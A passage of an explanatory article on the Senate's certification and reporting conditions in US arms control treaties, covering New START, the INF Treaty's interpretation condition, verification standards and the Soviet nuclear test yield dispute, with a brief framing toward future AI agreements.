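# Compliance certifications and reports required by the US Senate in arms control treaties, and their use for AI agreements

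## What are certification and reporting conditions, and what legal force do they have?

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the Senate seldom consents without attaching terms. In arms control, these have included conditions that require the president to certify that the United States can monitor the other side, report to Congress each year on whether the other side is complying, and consult the Senate if it is not. These conditions apply only within the US government and do not change the other country's obligations under the treaty. The Senate has attached them to nuclear arms treaties with Moscow and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the worldwide ban on chemical arms. It could also attach them to a treaty on artificial intelligence if a president submitted one.

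How firmly such a condition binds a president depends partly on procedure and partly on a constitutional dispute that peaked in 1988.

### From signature to entry into force

Signing a treaty does not bind the United States to it. Ericson (1988), in *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, a guide for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the signature as a commitment to seek the Senate's approval. The president sends the signed text to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations hears officials and outside witnesses. The committee may delay action indefinitely. The Genocide Convention stayed on its calendar from 1949 to 1986, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001). If a majority of the committee favours the treaty, the committee sends the full Senate a draft resolution of ratification, the text by which the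 Senate consents, with the committee's proposed terms included.

Senators often change those terms on the floor. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, left the committee with 10 conditions, 3 understandings and 13 declarations, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. The resolution the Senate adopted on 22 December 2010, by 71 votes to 26, had 14 conditions, 3 understandings and 12 declarations. Its full text is in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010).

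A simple majority can add or strike a term, but the resolution as a whole needs two-thirds. With all 100 senators voting, 34 can block a treaty, so a president who is a few votes short has good reason to accept whatever terms the doubters want. Ericson describes the terms as what the Senate demands in return for its consent.

The Senate's "resolution of ratification" has a misleading name, because the president ratifies the treaty, as Joseph Biden, then a senator, and John Ritch, who worked for the Foreign Relations Committee, point out in *The Treaty Power* (1989). After the Senate votes, the State Department prepares an instrument of ratification, which summarises what the Senate did. The president signs it, and the secretary of state countersigns and seals it. The president is not obliged to sign. William Howard Taft refused to ratify an agreement on arbitration because he objected to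 the Senate's terms. If the president signs, the two countries in a bilateral treaty normally exchange their instruments, while each country in a multilateral treaty deposits its own with a custodian. The treaty then enters into force, either immediately or after an interval it specifies.

The Senate's first requirements must be met between its vote and the exchange or deposit of the instrument of ratification. The president cannot properly use the Senate's consent until he has submitted the required certifications. Barack Obama sent his certifications for New START on 2 February 2011, six weeks after the vote. Bill Clinton sent his for the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, the day after the vote and four days before the convention took effect.

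The Senate attaches these conditions to its resolution of ratification, so they don't exist for executive agreements, which the president concludes without a two-thirds Senate vote. Presidents make many such agreements, including some on defence. The Senate has insisted on treaties most strongly in arms control. In the New START resolution, it declared that the United States may accept further militarily significant arms limits only by treaty.

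### Terms for the other party and terms for the president

An amendment changes a treaty's wording, while a reservation changes US obligations under the treaty without changing its wording. The Congressional Research Service describes both as counter-offers, which the other party may refuse. For example, the Senate insisted on removing a provision restricting American trade with the West Indies from the 1794 Jay Treaty with Britain, and the British government agreed.

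An understanding states how the United States interprets a passage of the treaty, without claiming to change it. The other party may still see the interpretation as a new demand, and calling it an understanding will not prevent that objection. A condition in the narrow sense requires nothing of the other party because it only directs the president.

The legal effect of these labels has been disputed. In 1979, when the Foreign Relations Committee was considering SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, former Yale Law School dean Eugene Rostow told it that a reservation had "the same effect as a letter from my mother". The committee responded by sorting its proposed terms into three groups: those that required nothing of the Soviet Union, those that required formal notice to it, and those that required its explicit agreement. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance assured the senators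 that terms in all three groups would bind the president equally. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan kept SALT II from reaching a Senate vote, but the Senate used the same groups in 1988 for the INF Treaty, which banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range.

Declarations are weaker than conditions and give the Senate's views or expectations. The headings in the New START resolution state that the conditions "shall be binding upon the President" and that the declarations "express the intent of the Senate". For example, a condition requires the president to send the Senate a yearly report that covers Russian compliance, while a declaration states only that the Senate "expects" briefings on compliance at least four times a year.

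A provision's heading does not always show whether it creates a duty, so a reader has to check the verb. In its resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the U.S. Senate (1997) put a very similar request for quarterly briefings among the binding conditions, yet kept the verb "expects". Around the same time, it began to attach to every treaty a standard declaration on treaty interpretation that "shall be binding upon the President".

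### What the president must do, and when

The president must fulfil some duties before the treaty can enter into force. For example, Obama had to certify that New START would not oblige the United States to give Russia flight data from launches of missile defence interceptors. Other duties recur, such as the New START report due by 31 January each year on both sides' reductions and on Russian compliance. The rest apply only if a particular event occurs. If the president determined that Russia was violating New START in a way that threatened US national security, the president had to consult the Senate, seek an urgent meeting with Russia at the highest level, and report on whether staying in the treaty still served American interests. A single clause can combine two of these timings, as when New START's conditions required the president to certify, before entry into force and every year afterwards,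 that the United States could effectively monitor Russian compliance.

The four verbs in these clauses (certify, report, determine, consult) ask for quite different things.

A certification is a statement signed by the president whose content the Senate has fixed in advance. The president can make or withhold the statement but has little room to change it. The White House's *Message from the President on the New START Treaty* (2011) shows how brief a certification can be. Six numbered paragraphs follow the words "I hereby certify that", and most of them repeat the Senate's wording almost exactly. Obama affirmed in one sentence that US monitoring capabilities were sufficient, and the message gives no evidence for this. That paragraph makes a factual claim, while the one on flight data interprets the treaty and two others state what Obama intended to do about modernising nuclear forces and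 funding two nuclear facilities. Congress can check a claim about capabilities against what intelligence agencies tell it, but intentions are much harder to check.

Reporting gives the president more flexibility than certification but requires more work. A report can describe partial compliance, disputed evidence and steps under way, which a yes-or-no certification cannot. The Senate has used reporting to soften the duty to certify. In the yearly New START report, the president had to either certify that Russia was complying or provide "a detailed discussion of any noncompliance".

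A presidential determination matters mainly because it triggers other duties, so a condition that depends on one lets the president decide whether those duties arise. The duty to consult on Russian violations begins "If the President determines" and sets no deadline for the finding. A president who suspected a violation but had not formally found one had no duty to consult the Senate under that clause. The finding also had to include both Russian misconduct and a threat to national security, so a president could concede the first, deny the second and still have no duty to consult.

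A requirement to consult obliges the president to talk to senators, but not to do as they wish. The Chemical Weapons Convention resolution comes closest to requiring more. One of its conditions concerns the Australia Group, an informal forum of countries that coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. If the president cannot certify each year that the group remains effective, the president must consult the Senate in order to obtain a resolution supporting continued membership of the convention. The condition does not specify what happens if the Senate refuses to pass one.

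### The claim that a condition is law

Biden and Ritch argue that a condition directed at the president acquires the force of domestic law "if and when the President acts upon the consent so conditioned". They reason that the president has no power to ratify a treaty alone, and that the resolution of ratification grants this authority on stated terms. A president who dislikes the terms may decline to ratify, but ratifying means accepting them.

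Both men had a stake, since Biden sponsored the most disputed condition of the period and Ritch worked on it. But their view also had conservative support. Ericson, writing for Heritage before that dispute reached the Senate floor, held that such terms bind the president as much as an act of Congress does. The Congressional Research Service likewise concluded that the president cannot ratify a treaty without giving effect to the Senate's terms, whatever their label.

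Ericson allows one exception, for a term with no plausible relation to the treaty. His example is an INF Treaty condition requiring the president to build a bridge across the Potomac. One of his authorities is *Power Authority of New York v. Federal Power Commission*, a 1957 decision in which a federal appeals court refused to treat as law a term that the Senate had attached to a treaty with Canada on the Niagara River, because the term dealt with a purely domestic matter. The Supreme Court later vacated the judgment because the dispute had become moot. A duty to report on another country's compliance easily passes Ericson's test. Whether it would pass under the 1957 court's reasoning is less certain, because a report from the president to Congress is, in one sense, entirely domestic.

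### The 1988 condition on treaty interpretation

The hardest test of the claim involved a condition unrelated to reports. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against missiles, and not to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced that he wanted a nationwide missile defence. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty did permit development and full-scale testing of systems that used new technologies.

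Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, first argued that both the negotiating record and the Senate's 1972 hearings supported the new reading. When senators checked the hearings and found that they did not, Sofaer blamed young lawyers on his staff and turned to a broader theory. In the version that the White House sent to the Senate in March 1988, an interpretation given to senators bound the president only if the Senate had "generally understood" it, "clearly intended" it and "relied upon" it.

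Biden and Ritch thought these tests almost impossible to meet, because it was unclear how many senators must speak before the Senate has "generally understood" something. They also thought the tests would perversely make the points of full agreement the easiest for a later president to reinterpret, since senators rarely spell out what everybody agrees on.

The INF Treaty reached the Senate in January 1988, which gave Biden an opportunity to act. He drafted a condition requiring the United States to interpret the treaty according to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared at the time of consent. The primary evidence of this understanding was the treaty's text and the Senate's resolution, followed by what the president's representatives had authoritatively told senators about the text's meaning. No president could adopt a different interpretation without new Senate consent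 or an act of Congress. Senator William Cohen, a Republican, added a clause for questions on which no shared understanding existed, which persuaded several of his party's leaders to support the condition. The Senate adopted it by 72 votes to 27 on 26 May, then rejected Senator Arlen Specter's attempt to add Sofaer's three tests to it by 67 to 30.

Reagan ratified the treaty anyway and exchanged instruments of ratification in Moscow on 1 June. In a message on 10 June (Reagan Library, 1988), he objected that the condition could give a treaty one meaning at home and another abroad, and that the Senate alone could not change principles of interpretation that the courts had recognised. He did not accept that a condition could "alter the allocation of rights and duties under the Constitution".

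Senator Claiborne Pell, the committee's chairman, replied that the condition defended the Constitution's division of powers and did not alter it, and that nothing the president said after ratifying could undo the condition's effect. Senator Sam Nunn called the letter "entertaining but irrelevant".

The two sides disagreed less than their statements suggested. Reagan accepted that a president must respect understandings reached with the Senate, said he had no intention of reinterpreting the INF Treaty, and predicted that the disagreement would have no practical effect. He objected only that the Constitution gives some powers to the president, and that the Senate cannot take them away in return for consenting to a treaty. Pell could agree with that in principle and still deny that it applied to this condition. They did not settle which powers those are.

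Later practice has favoured the Senate. The administrations of George H. W. Bush and Clinton both accepted the condition's principles, and the Senate kept repeating them, first in arms control treaties and then in all treaties. In 1996 the Justice Department relied on the condition to argue that a majority of both houses could approve a change to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, because the text mentioned an act of Congress as one way to change an interpretation. Its lawyers would have had no reason to use the condition this way if they thought it had no legal force. The Senate insisted on its two-thirds vote and in 1997 added a further condition to rule the argument out.

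Presidents have still maintained Reagan's reservation. In April 1997, Clinton told the Senate that he would implement all 28 conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but added that a condition "cannot alter the allocation of authority and responsibility under the Constitution" (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification*, 1997). He specifically mentioned diplomatic exchanges and the implementation of treaties. On that view, a simple duty to report is fairly safe from constitutional objection because it takes no decision away from the president. A clause that orders the president to seek a meeting with Russia is more open to objection.

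### Who could enforce a neglected duty

If a president ratifies a treaty and then sends no report, or a worthless one, the other country has no legal grounds to complain, because the reporting condition is not part of its agreement with the United States. No American court appears to have ever ordered a president to deliver a report that a resolution of ratification required.

The nearest guidance comes from reports required by ordinary statute. A 1986 act of Congress required the president to report every year on how Hawaii and the US territories were affected by a pact that let citizens of two Pacific island states move freely to the United States. Congress received one report in 1989 and no other until September 1996, ten months after Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and Hawaii sued. A trial judge found the 1996 report inadequate and ordered better ones, but the Ninth Circuit reversed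 that decision in *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998). The appeals judges reasoned that Congress had asked for the report for its own use, that its contents changed no one's rights, and that it was for Congress to object if the report was poor. They also quoted an earlier decision by another appeals court, whose judges had feared a flood of "failure-to-report cases".

The judges distinguished their case from a 1986 Supreme Court case about whaling. Under the fisheries law in that case, sanctions followed automatically if the secretary of commerce certified that a country was undermining conservation. Because the certification had this legal consequence, a court could review the secretary's refusal to make it. Most treaty conditions resemble the Pacific islands report, since nothing automatic follows from them. One exception is in the Chemical Weapons Convention resolution. After a first year of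 full payment, the Senate withheld half of the US contribution to the convention's regular budget until the president certified that the new organisation had an independent oversight office. A court would have a firmer basis for reviewing that certification, if a plaintiff had the right to sue.

The *Guerrero* ruling dealt with the quality of a report. The government never disputed that it had to file one, so the decision leaves some room for a suit over failing to file any report. Senators would be the natural plaintiffs, but in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress could not sue over a loss of legislative power because they had suffered no personal injury.

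That leaves political pressure, which the Senate can apply much more effectively before ratification than after. Before ratification, the president wants the treaty and cannot have it without the Senate's votes, or properly bring it into force without the certifications. Once the treaty is in force, the Senate can no longer withhold its consent, though it can hold hearings and make a neglected report embarrassing. Congress can also use its control over spending, as it did in the ABM Treaty dispute. The defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989, passed before the INF condition existed, blocked any tests that only the new interpretation would have allowed. But such a law must pass the House as well as the Senate, and needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

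The Senate can also make the next treaty harder to ratify. After the ABM Treaty dispute, some senators demanded the complete negotiating record of the INF Treaty, partly to show that they no longer trusted the administration's word. Reagan's officials handed over 31 bound volumes, testified at more than 70 hearings and answered over 1,300 written questions.

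## What does a president assert by certifying that a treaty can be verified?

When Obama certified that the United States could monitor New START, he combined in one sentence a factual claim about what American satellites, sensors and inspectors could observe and a judgement about how much undetected cheating the United States could tolerate. The certification did not cover whether Russia was keeping its promises, which officials judge separately once a treaty is in force.

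### Who judges what

Intelligence agencies judge how well they can monitor an activity. For New START they did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, a classified paper that gives the agencies' joint view. Such judgements are narrow and vary from one weapon to another. In 1992 the Senate was considering START I, an earlier treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's New START report, Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, testified that his analysts would have difficulty counting Russian warheads and any mobile missiles that were not deployed. The Senate's intelligence committee expected low confidence about how many cruise missiles a bomber actually carried. These judgements did not settle whether the treaty was good enough to approve.

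For any arms control agreement that the United States concludes, the secretary of state must then report to Congress "the degree to which the components of such agreement can be verified". This requirement dates from 1977 and is now codified as *Verification of compliance* (22 U.S.C. 2577). The secretary must assume that the other party could use every method of concealment that the agreement does not expressly prohibit, and could change its normal practices to make verification harder. Loose drafting therefore counts against an agreement. START I, for example, banned "concealment measures" but exempted "concealment practices" at missile bases, and defined neither term. New START repeated the provision.

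The law requires the secretary to report the degree to which an agreement can be verified, but it sets no minimum standard, so someone else has to decide whether that degree is enough. Its opening words used to refer to ensuring that agreements could be "adequately verified", but Congress deleted "adequately" in 1999. After an agreement enters into force, the secretary must also tell Congress about any significant loss in the US capacity to verify it. The chairman or the senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can demand an assessment of a proposal during negotiations.

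A weakness of this arrangement is that the State Department often assesses agreements that its own diplomats negotiated. Christopher Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, raised this problem with a proposed ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, the Obama administration's chief arms negotiator, would help negotiate the ban and also have the statutory duty to report on whether it could be verified. Ford, who later became an assistant secretary of state under Donald Trump, wrote that hawks feared the department would describe whatever it could negotiate as "effective verification".

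The annual compliance report covers a third question, whether the other party is complying. The State Department prepares the report with the concurrence of the director of national intelligence, after consulting the secretaries of defense and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). If the secretary of defense believes another country has breached a treaty and the latest report omits the matter, the U.S. Code requires the secretary to notify the president, who must promptly have the State Department arrange a review by all the agencies concerned.

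A treaty can do well on one of these judgements and badly on another. If the United States monitors a country closely and catches it cheating, verification has worked even though the country has not complied. The United States may also have no evidence of cheating because it can monitor little of what the country does.

### Effective verification

The usual American standard comes from Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator who explained it to the Senate in 1988 during the hearings on the INF Treaty. He said verification is effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant breach of the treaty's limits "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator any gain.

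In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition at the START I hearings and added a second test. According to *Presidential Report to the Congress*, by the physicist David Hafemeister, Baker said verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk to American security. The second test is harder for intelligence agencies to meet because small violations are harder to see than large ones, but a pattern takes time to form, which gives the agencies more chances to notice it. Ford calls the two tests together the Nitze-Baker standard and thinks it is the closest thing to an official standard.

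Most of the argument is about the words "militarily significant", because they determine how small a violation the United States must be able to detect. Ford used the proposed ban on nuclear material to show how much that threshold can vary. China then had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, and enough secret material for another 30 would not have upended the strategic balance. For a country with no nuclear weapons, material for one or two would matter a great deal. In a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, a single hidden bomb would be significant immediately. The same inspectors and instruments could therefore effectively verify a ban among the nuclear powers but not a worldwide one.

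In 2010 the Foreign Relations Committee judged New START "effectively verifiable", even though it conceded that it would still be difficult to know for certain how many warheads Russia had deployed or how many mobile missiles it held in reserve. Gates had described the same two problems in 1992. Gates, by then secretary of defense, gave much of the reason for the committee's judgment in a letter to it. He wrote that Russia could not cheat or break out of the treaty to a militarily significant degree, partly because of the treaty's inspections and data exchanges and partly because of the design of American forces. Submarines at sea would survive an attack however many extra warheads Russia built, and the United States could quickly load more warheads onto its own missiles and bombers.

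A president who certifies effective verification is also vouching for the strength of US forces, because the same monitoring might not have been enough if the arsenal had been more vulnerable. The committee also added the proviso that the government give high priority to using the treaty's inspections and its own national technical means. A certification that is true when the president signs it can therefore become false if intelligence agencies move their satellites and analysts to other work.

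The standard also leaves much to political judgment. In the 1980s, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, published a study of the official shift from "adequate" to "effective" verification. According to the study, "adequate" reflected a doctrine that small changes in large arsenals did not matter, while "effective" reflected a doctrine that even marginal superiority was valuable. Yet SIPRI recommended requiring only that militarily significant violations be detected in time to respond, which is almost exactly how Nitze later defined "effective" to the Senate. By then, the disagreement was about which violations were significant rather than which adjective to use.

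People could look at the same Soviet conduct and disagree about whether it was militarily significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations often had been, citing a new missile, the SS-25, and missile-tracking radar. Hafemeister agrees that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly violated the ABM Treaty, but denies that it had any military significance in helping to shoot down American missiles.

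### What random inspections can support

Suppose that a treaty requires the other party to declare 100 sites, and that American inspectors visit 18 of them each year, chosen at random. New START also allowed 18 inspections a year, but the rest of this example is invented. If one site is violating the treaty, the chance of visiting it in a given year is 18%. If three are, the chance that inspectors miss all of them is 82/100 × 81/99 × 80/98, or about 55%, so the chance of visiting at least one is about 45%.

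| Sites in violation | Chance of visiting at least one in a year | What the figure would support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 declared site | 18% | No certification that inspections would reveal a violation at a single site |
| 3 declared sites | about 45% | No certification for one year; after three years of new random choices the chance is about 84%, which might satisfy Baker's test |
| 10 declared sites | about 88% | A certification of effective verification, if a militarily significant violation needs at least ten sites and a year's delay would not be too long |
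| Any number of undeclared sites | 0% | Nothing; the president would have to rely on satellites and other intelligence |

How many sites a dangerous violation would need is a military question that can't be settled from the inspection figures. If one site is enough, a president should not certify effective verification based on an 18% chance of detection, but if it takes ten, the same inspections look quite good. Neither Nitze's definition nor the statute sets a minimum probability, so one president might accept 88% and another might not.

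Inspectors can also visit a violating site and fail to recognise the violation. If they had only an even chance of recognising it at each such site they visited, the chance of finding at least one violation would fall to 9% with one violating site, about 25% with three and about 62% with ten. The calculation also assumes that the host cannot remove evidence before inspectors arrive. New START addressed this by requiring a base to stop moving out missiles and other large items within an hour after inspectors named it.

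Certifying that the other party is complying requires more evidence than certifying that violations are detectable. Eighteen inspections would all be clean 82% of the time even if one declared site were in violation, so clean results give little reason to rule out a single violating site. If ten sites were in violation, all eighteen inspections would be clean only about 12% of the time. After a clean year, a president could fairly certify that inspectors had found no violation and that widespread cheating at declared sites was unlikely, but certifying that the other party was in full compliance would go well beyond the evidence.

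The Foreign Relations Committee reasoned similarly about New START, under which inspectors could count the warheads on up to ten missiles a year. Each inspection that found no discrepancy would raise confidence that Russia was not cheating, especially on a large scale. But the committee warned that a discrepancy could be hard to interpret, because Russia was free to put different numbers of warheads on missiles of the same type. If inspectors found more warheads on a missile than Russia had declared for it, but no more than on others of its type, the cause might be a record-keeping error. Several such discrepancies would suggest systematic cheating, though the cheating might still be difficult to prove.

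### Violations, likely violations and concerns

Because evidence is often incomplete, compliance reports distinguish established violations from suspected ones. The State Department now uses "violation" only when the United States has determined that a country broke a legally binding obligation. When there is reason to suspect a violation but the facts or the law are uncertain, the department reports "compliance concerns" and makes no determination. For political commitments, which are not legally binding, it uses "adherence" instead of "compliance".

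Officials in the 1980s used more grades and defined them less clearly. Reagan (1987) told Congress that the Soviet Union "has violated" several agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, but that it "has likely violated" a limit on nuclear tests. Other findings included "probable violation", "highly probable" and "potential" violations. Nobody seems to have attached numbers to these phrases, although they sound like a scale of probability.

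Politicians cared about the difference between a probable violation and a plain one. In late 1985, Senator Steve Symms, in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, asked Reagan to upgrade one "highly probable" ABM Treaty violation and one "potential" one to plain violations, and to publish the result before a summit with the Soviet leader. The president made the final decision. Frank Carlucci, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, described to Reagan how a presidential directive recorded the administration's findings on each treaty, from "clear violations" to "troublesome Soviet activities".

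A grade such as "probable violation" measures how sure the government is, not how serious the conduct is. A report that the Senate required when it approved START I listed six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty. In one, the Soviet Union refused for ten days in 1990 to let Americans x-ray missiles leaving a factory. In another, inspectors found two missiles at a base that should have sent them away. Hafemeister judges all six militarily insignificant. The report's only "probable violation" was arguably more serious, since it concerned undeclared missiles of a banned type that Moscow had supplied to three Eastern European countries.

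The wording can also shift the burden of proof. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) quotes the 2005 compliance report's judgment that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the convention. The 2010 report stated only that it was unclear whether Russia had met its obligations on the weapons it had inherited. By 2020 the available information did "not allow the United States to conclude" that Russia had destroyed or converted them. The 2005 wording is an accusation, while the later wordings leave Russia to show that it has complied. A president who "cannot certify" compliance may be in any of these positions, so the Senate has to read the report to find out which.

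*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (Barry O'Neill, 1991) uses a simple model to show that one verification system can be better than another at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms, even if its evidence is more ambiguous. American officials of the period had looked for systems that gave unambiguous evidence, but O'Neill's model implies that this was the wrong criterion.

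### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

The "likely" violation in Reagan's 1987 message concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974. The treaty limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries did not ratify it until 1990, but from 1976 both governments said they were observing the limit.

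American analysts estimated the yields of Soviet tests from earthquake-like waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. Gregory van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula as

M = A + B log q + bias

where M is the measured seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants derived from earlier tests of known yield. Most of those earlier tests took place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so an explosion there produces a stronger signal than an equal explosion in Nevada. The bias term corrects for this. If analysts set it too low by an amount d, they overstate the yield by a factor of 10^(d/B). The United States had seen how large the error could be in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula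 gave 300 kilotons.

In 1977 a scientific panel advising the Air Force agreed unanimously that estimates of Soviet test yields should be lowered. It recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be relatively sure of not underestimating the tests. This was a defensible way to avoid missing violations, but it meant that legal tests close to the limit could look illegal. Conservative critics thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had adopted it to avoid challenging Moscow, lowering the estimates for tests that had earlier seemed to reach 300 kilotons.

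Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, says that the six agencies that reviewed the evidence that year were evenly split. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. They disagreed about the size of the bias term. Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. Hafemeister believes that the process was politicised to relieve the pressure on the United States to join Mikhail Gorbachev in a complete ban on nuclear testing.

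The administration first made the charge in January 1984, earlier than this account suggests. The U.S. Government's *NSDD 161*, a secret directive, confirmed that finding of "likely violation" while acknowledging "ambiguities" and "verification uncertainties". So in 1987 Reagan was deciding whether to keep an accusation he had already made in public several times, and dropping it would have meant admitting a mistake.

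Van der Vink and Paine agree with Hafemeister about the bias term and identify a second error in how officials interpreted the measurement uncertainty. Officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and Soviet planners could not control whether a measurement came out too high or too low. With the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but no more than random error would produce if every Soviet test had complied.

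Presidents had disagreed about whether the same margin of error was acceptable. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted it because they expected to notice sustained testing above the limit and thought an occasional larger test would gain the Soviet Union little. Reagan's Defense Department argued that even an occasional test at 300 to 450 kilotons could be militarily significant, because most Soviet long-range missiles by then carried warheads of around 500 kilotons.

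In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating", he went on. His explanation conflated whether the United States could verify compliance with whether the Soviets were complying. Poor monitoring is a reason to be unsure about compliance, but it cannot by itself make a violation likely.

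Later that year the two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites. The American method, called CORRTEX, used a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. When the Americans demonstrated CORRTEX to Soviet scientists in Nevada, it measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The State Department replied that the test conformed to the treaty. Soviet seismic stations, using the kind of method that Washington had called unreliable, measured the same test at 140 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded the same year that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

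George H. W. Bush dropped the charge in 1990. Hafemeister attributes this to the CORRTEX measurements in Kazakhstan and a proper correction for geology, and thinks the correction alone should have been enough. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the February 1990 compliance report omitted "likely violation" while still stating that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, and it did not acknowledge that the earlier analysis was wrong. The two countries ratified the treaty that December, with new provisions for measuring each other's tests.

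Both accounts come from interested parties, so their claims about motive deserve some caution. Hafemeister's department had lost the argument in 1987, and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and wanted the United States to consider a complete test ban. Published work of the time supports their claims about the measurements. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) also traced the accusations to a failure to allow properly for geology.

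## What did the Senate ask for in the INF Treaty and START I, and where did annual reports come from?

Reagan's accusation about Soviet nuclear tests reached Congress in a series of reports that began in January 1984. The State Department's annual compliance report descends from that series, and no treaty created it. Congress first asked for reports on Soviet conduct, then in 1985 passed an ordinary law requiring them every year, more than two years before the INF Treaty came to the Senate. In 1988 a small group of senators tried to delay that treaty until Reagan certified various facts, mostly about the Soviet Union, but they lost every vote. The Senate made a more original request with START I in 1992, asking for a report that would weigh Soviet violations against what Moscow had done to comply.

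### From a request to a law

The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* reproduces a secret order that Reagan issued in February 1987. In it, he counted four reports he had given Congress, at its request, over the previous three years. His administration wrote three of them, in January 1984, February 1985 and December 1985, and an independent advisory committee wrote the other.

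By the end of 1988, Reagan was citing a statute as the basis for the report. In his *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, Reagan (1988) wrote that he was forwarding that year's report "pursuant to Public Law 99-145", the defence authorisation act for 1986. In a statement the same day, the White House attributed the report to the same law and described it as annual (Reagan Library, 1988).

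By 1992, section 52 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act required the yearly report, which the Foreign Relations Committee was calling the "Pell report" after the committee's chairman. Congress has since amended and renumbered the provision, which is now 22 U.S.C. 2593a. It requires the president to report by 15 April each year on whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements.

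The Senate attaches a condition to one treaty, but the annual report required by this kind of law covers many agreements, including some to which the Senate never consented. In 1987, for example, the administration repeated its finding that the Soviet Union had broken the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 political declaration, by giving incomplete notice of a military exercise in 1981. The Final Act is not a treaty, so the Senate could not have attached a condition to it. The report also goes to both chambers, and Reagan addressed identical letters to the Speaker of the House and the president of the Senate.

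Reagan's officials wrote a classified and an unclassified version of each report. In 1987 they left out of the public version any issue they had not yet raised with Moscow. Reagan's directive also listed the purposes of briefings on the findings, including keeping up pressure on the Soviet Union and building support for American responses. He wanted to persuade as well as inform, and anyone using the reports as evidence of Soviet conduct should allow for that.

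Officials also found it easier to repeat a finding than to withdraw one. In 1985 they had concluded that the Soviet Union was involved in using toxins as weapons in Laos, Kampuchea (now Cambodia) and Afghanistan. In 1986 they studied continuing reports of attacks but confirmed none with toxins or lethal chemicals in any of the three countries. They decided that this gave them no reason to amend the 1985 finding. That was defensible, since the finding concerned earlier years, but it left unclear what evidence would have changed their minds.

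The findings had a large consequence before the INF Treaty existed. On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the limits in SALT II and in SALT I, an expired interim agreement from 1972. In his directive, he gave continued Soviet noncompliance as the primary reason. That November the United States exceeded SALT II's limits by deploying one more bomber equipped to carry cruise missiles. The findings may not have been decisive, however. The United States had never ratified SALT II, which would have expired at the end of 1985 even if ratified, and Reagan had also complained about the Soviet military build-up and the slow pace of negotiations. After abandoning the two agreements, he dropped Soviet conduct under them from the body of the next report.

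A different yearly report had already embarrassed the administration. The law required the president to send Congress yearly statements on the arms control impact of American weapons programmes. Biden and Ritch point out that the Reagan administration's early statements gave the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, before the administration's lawyers came up with the new one. Critics could therefore quote the administration against itself, though nobody had designed the statements for that purpose.

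### The certifications that the Senate refused

Critics of the INF Treaty complained that the reports led to nothing. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that the Soviet Union had benefited from its violations since 1961 because Washington had never reacted effectively. It argued that the Senate should write penalties into the new treaty if the administration would not.

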